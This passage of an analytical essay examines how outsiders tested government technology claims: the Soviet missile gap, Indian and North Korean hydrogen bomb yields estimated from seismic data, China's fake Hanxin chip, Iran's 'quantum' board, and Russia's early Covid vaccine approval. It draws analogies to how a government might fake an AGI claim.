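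*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, recounts how American analysts interpreted the speech. Several months later, a CIA paper accepted mass production as fact. The analysts had some reason to believe this, because they knew from tracking the test flights that the missile worked, and they assumed that a country with a working missile would deploy it widely. They had no launch sites to count, so they estimated how many missiles one or two factories could make and projected the number of launchers from that. The air force dissented and usually wanted a higher figure.

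| Date of estimate | Soviet launchers in 1961 | Air force figure for 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 | Air force figure for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 (CIA's preferred figure) | Between 50 and 200 | About 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 75–125 | About 250 |
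| Actual number | 4 | | 91 | |

Some evidence suggested that the Soviet missile claims were wrong. An expert panel had expected the Soviets to make 30 to 40 test flights by August 1959, but they had made only 25, and the panel dropped the idea that they were running a crash programme. In February 1960 Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, reported that nobody had found a launch site. By April analysts from several agencies had examined about 95 suspected places and confirmed only the test range, at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Inlow had also asked American contractors what it takes to deploy missiles. Their evidence suggested that a force of 500 would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, and somebody should have noticed work on that scale.

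The air force argued that American intelligence was missing the evidence. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's overview for the CIA, notes that the air force was also the service that stood to gain most from a big Soviet force. The army and navy gave much lower figures. Self-interest explains the order of the estimates fairly well, but it can't fully explain the estimates themselves, because even the lowest ones were too high for years.

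### What the U-2 and Corona added

The U-2, a high-flying American spy plane, photographed the Soviet missile test range at Tyuratam in August 1957, so the Americans knew early on that the range was real. But to show that Khrushchev was bluffing, they had to rule out missiles everywhere else he might have put them in the enormous Soviet Union. President Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests.

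On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. His planned route included suspected missile complexes at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Both were real missile complexes, and Parkinson and Potter believe his photographs would have identified them. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended that day.

Corona, a secret programme of photographic satellites, replaced the U-2 flights. After a long run of failures, it succeeded in August 1960. That one mission produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, though they were less sharp. A mission in December photographed the first operational ICBM site, at Plesetsk. By September 1961 the Americans had good coverage of more than half the territory where the Soviets were most likely to have put ICBMs. Deployed sites were easier to recognise because they looked much like the installations at the test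 range. Interpreters ruled out many suspected sites and found two complexes that nobody had suspected.

Meanwhile Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, was secretly meeting American and British officers. In spring 1961 he told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed. His word alone did not settle the matter, and the June 1961 estimate still allowed for 50 to 100 launchers. Satellite pictures taken that summer supported his account.

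The analysts' revised estimate of 21 September 1961, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was 10 to 25 launchers. The first Soviet ICBM was reliable but cumbersome, and its super-cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long. The analysts believed this was why Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

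If the analysts were right about the date, Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles after his government had decided not to make many. Perón had probably believed what Richter told him about fusion, but Khrushchev almost certainly knew his own claim was false. His broader threat still had substance, because the same analysts counted 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe.

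The September estimate was still too high for 1961, but the true number of launchers in mid-1963 was 91, within its forecast of 75 to 125.

### Whether American leaders believed him

Writers disagree about how Americans treated the Soviet claims. According to an unsigned account on the website Weapons and Warfare, Eisenhower knew from U-2 photographs and other intelligence that Khrushchev was lying, but kept quiet to protect his sources. Bird and Bird think that responsible officials generally accepted the mistaken estimates, which they call reasonable, and that the U-2 never answered the crucial question. The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose account they reprint, puts more weight on motive, arguing that Americans who wanted a larger military budget, a tougher foreign policy or a change of president found the Soviet boasts useful.

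Eisenhower may well have doubted Khrushchev's claims, but he can't have known from the U-2 alone that they were false, because it had covered so little of the Soviet Union. His administration did not act as if it had proof. In 1959 his defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because analysts were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Senators led by Lyndon Johnson found this change suspicious, and they had some reason to, since the administration would not reveal its sources.

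John F. Kennedy, another of the senators who had taken the air force's side, became president in January 1961. Roswell Gilpatric, his deputy defence secretary, recalled many years later in an interview with the broadcaster WGBH that officials had concluded by February or March that America was ahead in missiles. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, embarrassed the White House by telling reporters so. The June estimate suggests intelligence analysts were still much less sure than Gilpatric remembered.

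### The Gilpatric speech and the price of the bluff

On 25 September 1961, four days after the new estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had been one of the loudest in warning of a missile gap, published its main finding. On 21 October Gilpatric gave the official version to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia, in a speech that Kennedy and the State Department had approved. He said the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to accept "the Kremlin boasts" at face value, as Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman* reports. He put the number of American heavy bombers at 600, according to extracts in Time's *Our Real Strength*. He also said that after a surprise attack, the United States could still hit back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in striking first.

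Gilpatric did not mention satellites or publish any photographs, so the public had to take his word for it, but Khrushchev knew how many missiles he had and could tell that the Americans had found out. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric said the speech had to do with the dispute over access to Berlin and with talks among the NATO allies.

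Khrushchev seems to have gained little from his missile claims. He had demanded a German peace treaty on Soviet terms within six months, but NATO stood together and he let the deadline pass in the first half of 1959, even though American analysts then believed he was mass-producing missiles. The Soviet Union looked stronger than it was for a few years, but the people it impressed most were Americans, who started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once after the Soviet successes of 1957. The United States was ahead in ICBMs by 1961 and probably from 1959.

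Sputnik would have frightened Americans even if Khrushchev had never boasted, and nobody can tell how much of their reaction was due to the real rocket and how much to the imaginary stockpile. Staying silent had not prevented a reaction either. The Soviet Union did not announce its 1949 atomic test, but within eight months American officials had written a report known as NSC 68, which called for massive military spending, in part because of the Soviet bomb. Khrushchev's boasts probably made it easier to win support for a large build-up, and RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the scare set patterns in the arms race that outlasted the Cold War.

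The build-up also continued after the government gave up the belief that had helped to justify it. In the speech that announced American superiority, Gilpatric said the government had sped up deliveries of Polaris missile submarines and enlarged production capacity for the new Minuteman ICBM.

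## Hydrogen bomb claims by India in 1998 and North Korea in 2016 and 2017

American scientists identified the Soviet bombs of 1949 and 1953 from radioactive debris in the air. When a bomb explodes deep underground, most of the debris stays in the rock, but the ground still shakes. India and North Korea both announced hydrogen bombs after underground tests. In each case outsiders soon had a rough idea of the explosion's size, but they still cannot say for certain what kind of bomb caused it.

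### Sizing a bomb from another continent

An underground explosion sends pressure waves through the Earth. After North Korea's test of 3 September 2017, the waves took 11 minutes to reach seismometers in Norway, 7,360 kilometres away. Seismologists can tell these waves from an earthquake's because an explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. They calculate a magnitude from the height of the waves.

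They then estimate the yield, which is the energy released, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). NORSAR's *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*, by a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, uses this common formula:

magnitude = 0.75 × log(yield) + k

The logarithm is to base ten, and k is a constant that depends on the rock at the test site. Seismologists normally work out k from earlier tests of known yield at the same site. Nobody outside North Korea knows the yield of any North Korean test, so NORSAR used a value of 4.3 from a Soviet test site in the Arctic. For a magnitude of 6.1, the calculation is as follows.

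1. Subtract k: 6.1 − 4.3 = 1.8.
2. Divide by 0.75: 1.8 ÷ 0.75 = 2.4.
3. Raise ten to that power: 10^2.4 ≈ 250 kilotons, about 17 times the Hiroshima bomb.

The third step magnifies small errors. An error of 0.1 in the magnitude or in k changes the yield by more than a third, and an error of 0.3 changes it by a factor of two and a half. Monitoring agencies' first magnitude estimates often differ by more than that. 38 North's *Sixth Nuclear Test Detected at Punggye-ri, Declared to be a Hydrogen Bomb* (2017) reported that the US Geological Survey initially gave this test a magnitude of 5.2 and soon raised it to 6.3, while NORSAR and the test-ban treaty organisation, which runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, estimated 5.8. NORSAR's formula gives 100 kilotons for a magnitude of 5.8 and about 460 for 6.3.

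A wrong value of k once led the United States to suspect the Soviet Union of cheating. The two countries agreed in 1974 not to test bombs above 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration later said publicly that Soviet tests seemed to exceed the limit. Some American seismologists had put them at 300 to 500 kilotons, using a value of k from Nevada. Seismic waves travel better through the old, cold rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan than through the hot rock under Nevada, which damps them. The two countries eventually ran joint tests at both sites, which confirmed that seismologists had to correct for this difference, according to AGU's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* (2019), a press release from an association of earth scientists.

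Leaking gas can also provide evidence. Splitting uranium or plutonium produces xenon-133, a radioactive gas that may seep out through cracks in the rock. If a monitoring station detects it, and the winds could have carried it from the test site, the explosion was probably nuclear. This does not show that it was a hydrogen bomb, because fission bombs and hydrogen bombs both split heavy atoms.

### India's 43 kilotons

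On 11 May 1998 India announced that it had exploded three bombs together at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. It gave their yields as 43 kilotons for a hydrogen bomb, 12 for an ordinary fission bomb and 0.2 for a very small one. Two days later it announced two more small explosions, totalling 0.8 kilotons.

Terry Wallace, a seismologist at the University of Arizona, studied records from 22 stations. He concluded that the bombs of 11 May had released no more than 15 kilotons in total, and he found no sign of any explosion on 13 May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated*. Physics Today (1998) reported that scientists at American weapons laboratories estimated the first day's total at 15 to 25 kilotons. Pakistan responded with its own tests that month and claimed about four times the yield Wallace found.

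Sikka, Roy and colleagues (1998) gave a serious reply in *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran*, on behalf of the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), which had designed the hydrogen bomb. They pointed out that the two large bombs were a kilometre apart on an east-west line, so in most directions their seismic waves arrived slightly out of step and partly cancelled. Correcting for this raised the average magnitude to 5.39, from between 5.0 and 5.2. They also rejected Wallace's assumption that the rock resembled Kazakhstan's, and calculated a k of about 4.05 from India's 1974 test at Pokhran. They estimated a yield of 58 kilotons.

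Each correction roughly doubles the estimated yield. A magnitude of 5.2 and NORSAR's k of 4.3 give 16 kilotons. Raising the magnitude to 5.39 gives 28, and also lowering k to 4.05 gives about 60. Neither correction is absurd, but both favour the official figure, and the people who made them were assessing their own bomb. They also argued that if the main explosion was as big as they said, the nearest station in Pakistan could have missed the two small ones on 13 May.

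Douglas (2001), in *The yields of the Indian nuclear tests of 1998*, avoided the argument about k by comparing waves from the 1974 and 1998 tests at the same twelve stations. The 1998 total was at most about 40 kilotons if the 1974 bomb was 13 kilotons, and at most 25 if it was 8, as one Indian estimate had it. Surface waves pointed to 15 to 20 kilotons. Douglas thought the cancellation argument unjustified and concluded that the true total was closer to 20 than to 60. This is probably the best outside estimate, because it depends least on guesses about the rock.

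If the total yield was 20 kilotons and the fission bomb produced 12, the hydrogen bomb produced only about 8. Seismology could not show what kind of bomb it was. Ray Kidder, a former American weapons designer, thought that a hydrogen bomb could have produced such a small explosion, and Sikka and colleagues noted that the United States had tested one of only 2.3 kilotons. But India had announced a yield of 43 kilotons for its hydrogen bomb, far more than this estimate. Arms Control Wonk's *India's H Bomb Revisited* (2009) cites a trade journal's report that analysts at an American weapons laboratory had concluded that the bomb's second stage, which held the fusion fuel, failed to ignite.

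### The site director's account

In August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had directed the preparations at the test site, said publicly that the hydrogen bomb's yield was much lower than India had claimed. He gave details in *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure* (Santhanam, 2009), written with a former government science adviser. The fission bomb left a crater 25 metres across, but the hydrogen bomb, a few hundred metres away, left its shaft undamaged and the winch frame above it still standing. He argued that a 50-kiloton explosion should have destroyed both and left a crater almost 70 metres across.

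Anil Kakodkar, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, and R. Chidambaram, who had held the post in 1998, answered a few days later in a presentation that The Hindu reported, calling the tests "fully successful". They put the hydrogen bomb's yield at 45 kilotons and the fission bomb's at 15, whereas Santhanam had put the fission bomb's at 25. They said that the instruments of Santhanam's organisation had given faulty readings and that the two bombs had been in different kinds of rock. They also cited rock drilled from the hydrogen bomb's site, which contained a good deal of manganese-54 and sodium-22. Fast neutrons from fusion create both isotopes.

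Santhanam's figure of 70 metres looks wrong. The width of a crater grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so a bomb twice as powerful, at a comparable depth in similar rock, should leave a crater only about a quarter wider. His estimate of 25 kilotons for the fission bomb also exceeds Wallace's estimate for all the bombs of 11 May together, so the critics disagreed with each other too. But the intact shaft and winch frame are hard to explain away if he described them accurately. The isotopes suggest that some fusion took place but do not by themselves show how much. P. K. Iyengar, another former head of the commission, thought only part of the fusion fuel had burned, perhaps less than 10 percent.

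Both sides had a stake in the dispute, because Santhanam and Iyengar wanted India to stay free to test again, while Kakodkar and Chidambaram were arguing that it had no need to. According to Santhanam, the national security adviser called the rival teams and the heads of the armed services together in late 1998, and when they could not agree, he took a voice vote and announced that the government would stand by Chidambaram.

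India's hydrogen bomb probably did fall well short of its claimed yield. First attempts often do, and a Chinese test and the first attempt by one of the American weapons laboratories had failed in similar ways. But BARC, whose work was in question, analyzed the rock samples itself and is unlikely to give them to its critics.

### North Korea's first hydrogen bomb claim

In May 2010 North Korean state media announced that the country's scientists had achieved nuclear fusion but offered no evidence that outsiders could check. On 6 January 2016 North Korea said it had tested a hydrogen bomb.

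According to PBS's *North Korea claims successful hydrogen bomb test but nuclear experts are skeptical* (2016), the US Geological Survey measured the test at magnitude 5.1, and South Korea's spy agency estimated its yield at 6 kilotons. Another South Korean figure put the magnitude at 4.8. NORSAR's formula converts 4.8 to about 5 kilotons and 5.1 to about 12, so either way the bomb was less powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. Physics Today's *Experts continue to doubt North Korean hydrogen bomb claims* (2016) compared the test with an American one in 1971 that registered 6.8. Zhao (2016), in *Understanding the Small Yield of North Korea's Claimed H-Bomb Test*, noted that the magnitude was about the same as in the country's previous test, in 2013, and saw signs of incremental improvement but not a major advance.

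Experts abroad agreed that the explosion was nuclear but doubted that it came from a hydrogen bomb. Joe Cirincione, the president of a foundation that works against nuclear weapons, suggested in a report in The Peninsula that North Korea might have added a hydrogen isotope to an ordinary fission bomb. In this technique, called boosting, a little fusion releases extra neutrons, which make the fission more efficient. Because the added ingredient is a form of hydrogen, a government can call the result a hydrogen bomb, much as it could call a chatbot AGI by choosing a definition that fits.

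### September 2017

Twenty months later North Korea made almost the same claim about a much larger explosion. Shortly before the test, state media published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, inspecting a peanut-shaped device, the shape that a two-stage bomb would have. CSIS's *North Korea Conducts 6th Nuclear Test* reported that state media called the bomb a "two-stage thermonuclear weapon". The US Geological Survey put the magnitude at 6.3, which was 1.2 higher than its figure for January 2016. By NORSAR's formula, that means about 40 times the energy.

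Estimates of the yield varied widely. Gaebler, Ceranna and colleagues (2019), in *A multi-technology analysis of the 2017 North Korean nuclear test*, calculated 400 kilotons from a magnitude of 6.2, but thought this too high. The explosion was only about 600 metres down, so waves reflected from the mountain above it arrived with the direct ones and strengthened the signal. The standard magnitude calculation also assumes an earthquake and can overstate the size of a shallow explosion. Together, the two effects could account for 0.3 of the magnitude, which would reduce the yield to 160 kilotons. *The rise, collapse, and compaction of Mt. Mantap* (2018) combined seismic modelling with satellite radar, which showed that parts of the mountain moved sideways by up to 3.5 metres. The study that AGU publicised used all six North Korean tests to calibrate one another.

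| Who estimated | Yield in kilotons |
|---|---|
| South Korea's weather agency, soon after the test | 50–60 |
| US intelligence, as reported in the press | 140 |
| *The rise, collapse, and compaction of Mt. Mantap* | 120–304 |
| AGU | 148–328, most likely about 250 |
| NORSAR, revised estimate | 250 |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 160–400 |

Even a yield of 400 kilotons does not prove the bomb had two stages. Gaebler and colleagues point out that Britain exploded a boosted fission bomb of 720 kilotons in 1957. Thorne Lay, a seismologist who worked on the study that AGU publicised, thinks either a boosted bomb or a modest fusion bomb could have produced the 2017 explosion.

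Radioactive gas did not settle the question either. Within days, South Korea announced that it had found xenon-133, and the media attributed it to the test. Gaebler and colleagues traced the winds backwards and found that the gas had more likely come from North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. The best-placed station, at Ussuriysk in Russia, was out of order at the time. In October it detected three bursts of xenon that fit a slow leak from the test site, but the researchers could not rule out other sources.

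NORSAR judged North Korea's 2017 claim "more credible this time", and it may deserve a little more confidence than that. Britain's single-stage bomb of 1957 needed 118 kilograms of uranium-235, which is a lot for a country with a small stock, so it is a reasonable guess that North Korea used some sort of two-stage design. No outsider has inspected the bomb to confirm this.

### Missiles, and why a fixed discount fails

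North Korea has kept making claims that do not match what its neighbours observe. In March 2022 it announced the launch of a huge new intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-17. South Korea's defence ministry concluded that the missile launched was the older Hwasong-15. In June 2024 North Korea said it had tested a missile carrying several warheads, which had separated and flown to their own targets. South Korea's military said the missile had blown up in flight.

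North Korea made more disputed weapons claims in 2026. When it tested two missiles in September, a screen in its photographs showed a range of 908 kilometres. South Korea had measured ranges of about 450 and 600 kilometres, and a military spokesman told AP that the North's claims "cannot be 100% trusted". On 3 October North Korea fired a missile that it said had hit a target 1,000 kilometres away, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea says it conducted intermediate-range strategic missile drill* (2026). South Korea put the distance at more than 700 kilometres. Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, said that the missile had skipped along a wave-like path and that its enemies had lost track of it. She also said, without showing evidence, that it used artificial intelligence to change course at low altitude.

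South Korea's measurement is better evidence than her statement, but it doesn't fully refute it. Ground radar cannot follow a missile below the horizon, so a low, skipping flight might end farther away than the last point the radar saw. North Korea's reports are also not always exaggerated. State media said North Korea fired a single missile on 12 October, while Japan detected at least two, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea claims 'big success' in tactical missile test*.

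Governments that measure a rival's weapons also make claims about their own. That same month, South Korea announced its first test of a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound. North Korea's missile chief doubted the claim because the vehicle had no soot on it in the published photographs. South Korea's defence ministry replied that the vehicle's heat protection prevents soot (The Korea Times, *Defense ministry refutes Pyongyang's claim questioning Seoul's test of hypersonic glide vehicle*, 2026).

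Fixed rules for discounting claims can fail when a country's weapons improve. Dividing every claimed yield by four would have worked well for India and Pakistan in 1998, and treating North Korean announcements as false until proven would have worked for the hydrogen bomb claim of January 2016. But in September 2017 the second rule would have led a forecaster to dismiss a weapon that was, by most estimates, at least ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. North Korea had not become more honest in those twenty months, but its engineers had made progress. The seismic magnitude, which North Korea did not control, should have changed the forecaster's mind.

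A government's reputation for exaggeration can become outdated as its technical work continues. In AGU's press release, the NORSAR geophysicist Steven Gibbons recalled that many people were dismissive when North Korea's first test, in 2006, produced only a "little rumble" of about one kiloton. Looking back over all six tests, he called the programme very well executed.

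## Computer hardware shown as proof in China in 2003 and Iran in 2023

In 2003, Chinese officials in Shanghai showed reporters a computer chip they claimed was new, and in 2023 an Iranian admiral did much the same with a circuit board. Both displays relied on hardware that American companies had made, though they looked like better evidence than North Korea's photographs of its claimed hydrogen bomb, which nobody outside the country could examine. Foreigners recognised the Iranian board within a week. The Chinese chip fooled people for almost three years, until someone who had worked with its supposed inventor exposed him.

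### The Hanxin chip

The Chinese chip was a digital signal processor, a type of chip that phones, cameras and music players use to do fast arithmetic on streams of data such as sound and pictures. China imported about 83 percent of the chips it bought in 2004, according to AFP's *No word on charges for sacked Chinese scientist* (2006), and the government badly wanted a home-grown chip. Chen Jin, an engineer with a doctorate from the University of Texas, returned from America in 2000 and soon joined Shanghai Jiaotong University to develop it.

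Chen was a poor choice. Cao's *從「漢芯事件」看中國的科學腐敗* (2008), an article on scientific corruption in China, points out that both Chen's thesis and his job at the American company Motorola dealt with testing chips, not designing them. Chen's application described him as a former chip design manager with 14 papers on integrated circuits. According to Cao, the university never asked to see the papers.

On 26 February 2003 the Shanghai city government's press office launched Hanxin 1 ("Chinese chip") in front of city and ministry officials. A panel of eminent scientists and leaders of the state's high-technology research programme certified that it was the first of its kind in China and met advanced international standards. Chen's company announced orders for more than a million chips. Eleven days later the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Produces its Own DSP* (2003) called it a major breakthrough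 for the country's chip industry.

The story soon reached the foreign trade press. Clarke (2003), in *China follows Godson processors with DSP*, quoted an analyst at the research firm iSuppli, who named the Shanghai organisations that had manufactured, packaged and tested the chip. The analyst's performance figures came from the university's own researchers. Clarke called the performance modest for the manufacturing process used. This probably helped the fake, because a middling signal processor from a country investing heavily in chips gave nobody a reason to object. By contrast, physicists had dismissed Argentina's fusion claim within days because it was far beyond what anyone could do.

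By January 2004 Chen had announced two more versions of the chip. In *Shanghai chips away at high tech industry*, Zou (2004) reported praise from science ministry officials, and also reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was using one of the new chips and that IBM planned to use another. The article quotes nobody from either company. China Daily's *Chip scandal hurts high-tech push* (2006) lists the ministries of education and of science, the national planning commission and the Shanghai government among Chen's funders at that time. Prime Minister Wen Jiabao toured the laboratory. According to Cao, Chen obtained a total of over 100 million yuan, or about $12 million, across more than forty projects.

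### Sandpaper

Cao's description of the fraud comes from investigations that Chinese newspapers and magazines published in 2006. In August 2002 Chen's brother in the United States bought ten Motorola DSP56858 signal processors, which reached Chen in October. Chen got migrant workers to sand off the word "MOTOROLA", and a packaging company printed the Hanxin mark in its place. He then built a small MP3 player around the chip to show that it worked. He also collected false certificates stating that the chip had been designed, manufactured, packaged and tested in China. The manufacturer and testing centre on them are the ones the iSuppli analyst named. The Christian Science Monitor's *Research fraud rampant in China* adds that the item displayed at the launch was a painted piece of metal.

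Late in 2005 some colleagues fell out with Chen and wrote to the government. On 17 January 2006 a detailed account of the fraud appeared online, which the Monitor attributes to an assistant who feared being implicated. The university called the accusation pure invention and reserved the right to take legal action.

The Register's *Chinese academic fired for 'faking' chip designs* (2006) reports that two ministries and the Shanghai government opened an inquiry that January because of a letter they had received the month before. According to Cao, however, informants had reported Chen to more than forty central and local government bodies, which ignored them, and officials investigated only when more details became public.

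The inquiry took about two months, and the university announced the result on 12 May 2006. IT World Canada's *Chinese researcher fakes chip* gives the main findings. None of the four versions Chen had announced by then met its specifications. The newest supposedly had two processor cores but had only one, and another company had designed it. Hanxin 1 could not play MP3 files.

That last finding is odd, since Chen had demonstrated the chip with an MP3 player. Most likely there were two chips, a working one from Motorola to show visitors and a weaker one that Chen's team had produced. Reports differ on how much the university admitted. AFP wrote that the university's statement did not name the company whose work Chen had used, while the Monitor wrote that it identified a Motorola product. The evidence for the sandpaper story therefore comes mainly from whistleblowers and the Chinese press,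 though nothing in the official findings contradicts it.

The university dismissed Chen, and the government banned him from state research and demanded its money back. Chen had not admitted wrongdoing when The New York Times published *In a Scientist's Fall, China Feels Robbed of Glory* that month. Two years later, Cao noted that nobody had prosecuted him.

### Who was fooled

Xinhua's *Dean sacked for chip research fraud* (2006) gives the official version, that Chen deceived the appraisal teams from the ministries, the city and the university. Cao thinks the experts were complicit, and writes that Chen got well-known figures in the industry to provide false appraisals. The official version deserves some suspicion, because the science ministry, whose experts led the inquiry, had helped to pay for Hanxin and would have been embarrassed by complicity. But Cao does not name any expert who knew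 of the fraud.

Hanxin 1 would have been easy to check. Cao says that anyone who measured it and compared it with products already on sale would have found that it was a Motorola chip. People without access to the laboratory could have asked the supposed customers or looked for the chip in devices on sale, since a processor with a million orders should appear in some of them.

The panel, the Academy's notice, the ministry officials and the foreign analyst all seem to have relied on what Chen's group told or showed them. If so, a forecaster who treated their endorsements as four independent confirmations would have given the claim too much weight.

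Cao suggests that Chen's motive was like that of a concubine in the film *Raise the Red Lantern*, who pretends to be pregnant so that her husband will visit every day and she will really conceive. Cao thinks Chen hoped that the money from a fake chip would attract scientists able to design a real one. A government that believed it was a year or two from AGI could easily reason the same way, and announce early to bring in the money and people it needed to make the claim true.

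### Iran's quantum board

On 1 June 2023 Rear Admiral Habibollah Sayyari, a senior officer in Iran's regular armed forces, held up a circuit board during a ceremony at the naval university in Noshahr. State-linked news agencies described it as the first product of the university's "quantum processing algorithm". It would supposedly help the military detect vessels by analysing disturbances on the water's surface.

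The board was a ZedBoard, and the official photographs clearly showed its printed name, as Slashdot's *Iran Unveils 'Quantum' Device That Anyone Can Buy for $589 on Amazon* reported. On 8 June Gabriel Noronha, a former State Department adviser on Iran, posted a picture of the Amazon page where anyone could order one for $589. Iran International's *Iran's Claim Of Quantum Processor Draws Ridicule* (2023) came out the same day, one week after the ceremony.

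A ZedBoard is a development board, which engineers use to try out a design before building their own hardware. Its main chip combines an ordinary two-core processor with a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a block of logic circuits that the user can rewire by loading a new configuration. The maker suggests the board for jobs such as video processing and motor control, according to TweakTown's *Iran showcases quantum CPU for its military*.

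The ZedBoard has only ordinary bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum processor stores information in qubits, which may be tiny superconducting circuits or single trapped atoms. A qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and several qubits can share a joint state that cannot be described one qubit at a time. Many designs need refrigeration to near absolute zero, or lasers and a vacuum chamber, to maintain these states.

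Hackaday's *Iran's Military Quantum Claim* found a little truth in the story, since an ordinary computer can simulate a small quantum one and FPGAs are quite well suited to the work. But a full description of *n* qubits takes 2^n numbers, so each extra qubit doubles the memory required. At eight bytes per number, the ZedBoard's 512 megabytes would hold 2^26 numbers, enough for 26 qubits if the board stored nothing else. A laptop with 16 gigabytes could manage 31. Hackaday doubted that the navy would do better with this board than with a used laptop, and thought any realistic military use absurd. Even a real quantum computer would need data from a sensor to detect ships.

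The university soon backed down. PC Gamer's *Iran finally admits its 'quantum processor' was in fact not quantum* quotes a statement by its vice-chancellor for research, released through the Iranian news agency Tasnim, that the unveiling had given the country's media the false idea that the board was a quantum processor, "which was not the case". This treated the error as the media's misunderstanding, which was possible because the original phrase, the "product of a quantum processing algorithm", could just about describe an ordinary board running a program inspired by quantum computing. Molotov's remark about the secret of the atomic bomb had left similar room for retreat.

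It is unclear whether Sayyari knew what he was holding. He may have trusted the university, as Perón trusted Richter.

### Why one lasted a week and the other three years

Hanxin and Iran's board were both physical objects, but the board was easier to identify. Iran showed it whole, with the brand name on it, and hobbyists around the world knew the product, so one photograph was enough. Chen had removed the brand name from the Hanxin chip, and a packaged chip is a small black square that looks like thousands of others. Identifying it would have required testing it or opening it up, and most of the people who could do that worked for Chen or for the bodies that had backed him.

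The audiences also had different motives. Noronha had worked for a government hostile to Iran's and had good reason to look closely. In Shanghai, the university, the city and the ministries all stood to gain if the chip was real. Even in 2006, the university first responded by threatening the accusers.

Both fakes were also crude. A competent fraud would combine the strengths of each, with unrecognisable hardware and a claim too modest for anyone to bother checking. That foreigners caught Iran quickly is therefore only weak evidence that they would catch a more careful government.

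### The same tricks in software

AI software can't be photographed like a circuit board, so a false claim of AGI would probably look more like Hanxin than like the ZedBoard. A government could present somebody else's working system as its own, or people could be doing the work attributed to the AI.

An older trick is to hide the people doing the work. From 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen, an inventor at the Habsburg court, exhibited a chess-playing automaton known as the Turk. Before each game the exhibitor opened the cabinet's doors to show the clockwork, but in a fixed order that gave the chess player inside time to move out of sight. In April 2025, American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud, alleging that he had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases when workers overseas were doing it by hand.

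Hiding human experts behind a machine is a good way to fake AGI, because the usual definitions compare the machine with people. The experts would pass any test of human-level ability that gave them enough time. They would fail on speed and volume, since they could not write a long report in a minute or talk to ten thousand strangers at once, but a televised conversation with one minister would expose neither weakness. The deception would be even harder to detect if an ordinary chatbot drafted the answers and experts corrected them before anyone saw them.

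Putting a local name on a foreign model is the closest equivalent of what Chen did with sandpaper. Some developers release models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. A government could take one, train it a little further and rename it. Its system could also quietly pass each question to a foreign company's servers and display the reply. Cutting the system's outside connection would reveal that it relied on foreign servers, but it wouldn't reveal a renamed model. To detect one, testers would have to ask the new system and known models the same questions and look for the same peculiar mistakes.

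A renamed model would work, just as Motorola's chip did, so a demonstration of ordinary tasks would go well. The demonstration would show only that the government had access to a good model, as many governments and companies do, and not that the country had built the model or that the model was AGI.

Chen's scheme needed his brother, a packaging company, false paperwork and a laboratory of about a hundred people, and one of them eventually talked. A few engineers could reroute a chatbot's questions, so a software fake might have fewer potential whistleblowers. But if the government opened the system to the public, thousands of strangers could expose the fake by asking questions that nobody had prepared for. A government with something to hide would more likely show the system only to invited guests.

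## Russia's approval of a Covid vaccine before its main trial

Unlike the Shanghai chip and the Iranian circuit board, the Covid vaccine that Russia announced in 2020 really had been designed by the country's own scientists, and it turned out to work, but the government made its claim early. On 11 August Vladimir Putin announced at a televised government meeting that Russia had registered the world's first Covid vaccine that morning. He said he knew that it was "quite efficient" and repeated that it had "passed all necessary tests" (Interfax, *Russia becomes first country to register Covid-19 vaccine*, 2020). He also said that one of his daughters had already taken it (Rudnitsky, *Vladimir Putin says his daughter has received Russia's first approved COVID-19 vaccine*, 2020).

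The Gamaleya institute, a state laboratory in Moscow, developed the vaccine, and its promoters called it Sputnik V after the 1957 satellite. MPR News' *Russia clears virus vaccine despite scientific skepticism* (2020) describes being first as a matter of national prestige for the Kremlin and notes that Putin had ordered officials to shorten clinical trials. At the meeting, he asked whether any other country had registered a vaccine.

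### What trials establish, and what Russia had

Developers normally test a vaccine on people in three phases. In phase 1 they give it to a few dozen healthy volunteers and watch for dangerous reactions. In phase 2 they check whether the immune system responds, usually by measuring antibodies. Too few of these volunteers catch the disease to show whether the vaccine prevents it, so in phase 3 developers recruit thousands of people and give a random selection of them a placebo, without telling the volunteers or their doctors who got which. Once enough people have fallen ill, they compare the two groups. A trial this large can also reveal side effects too rare to show up in a few dozen people.

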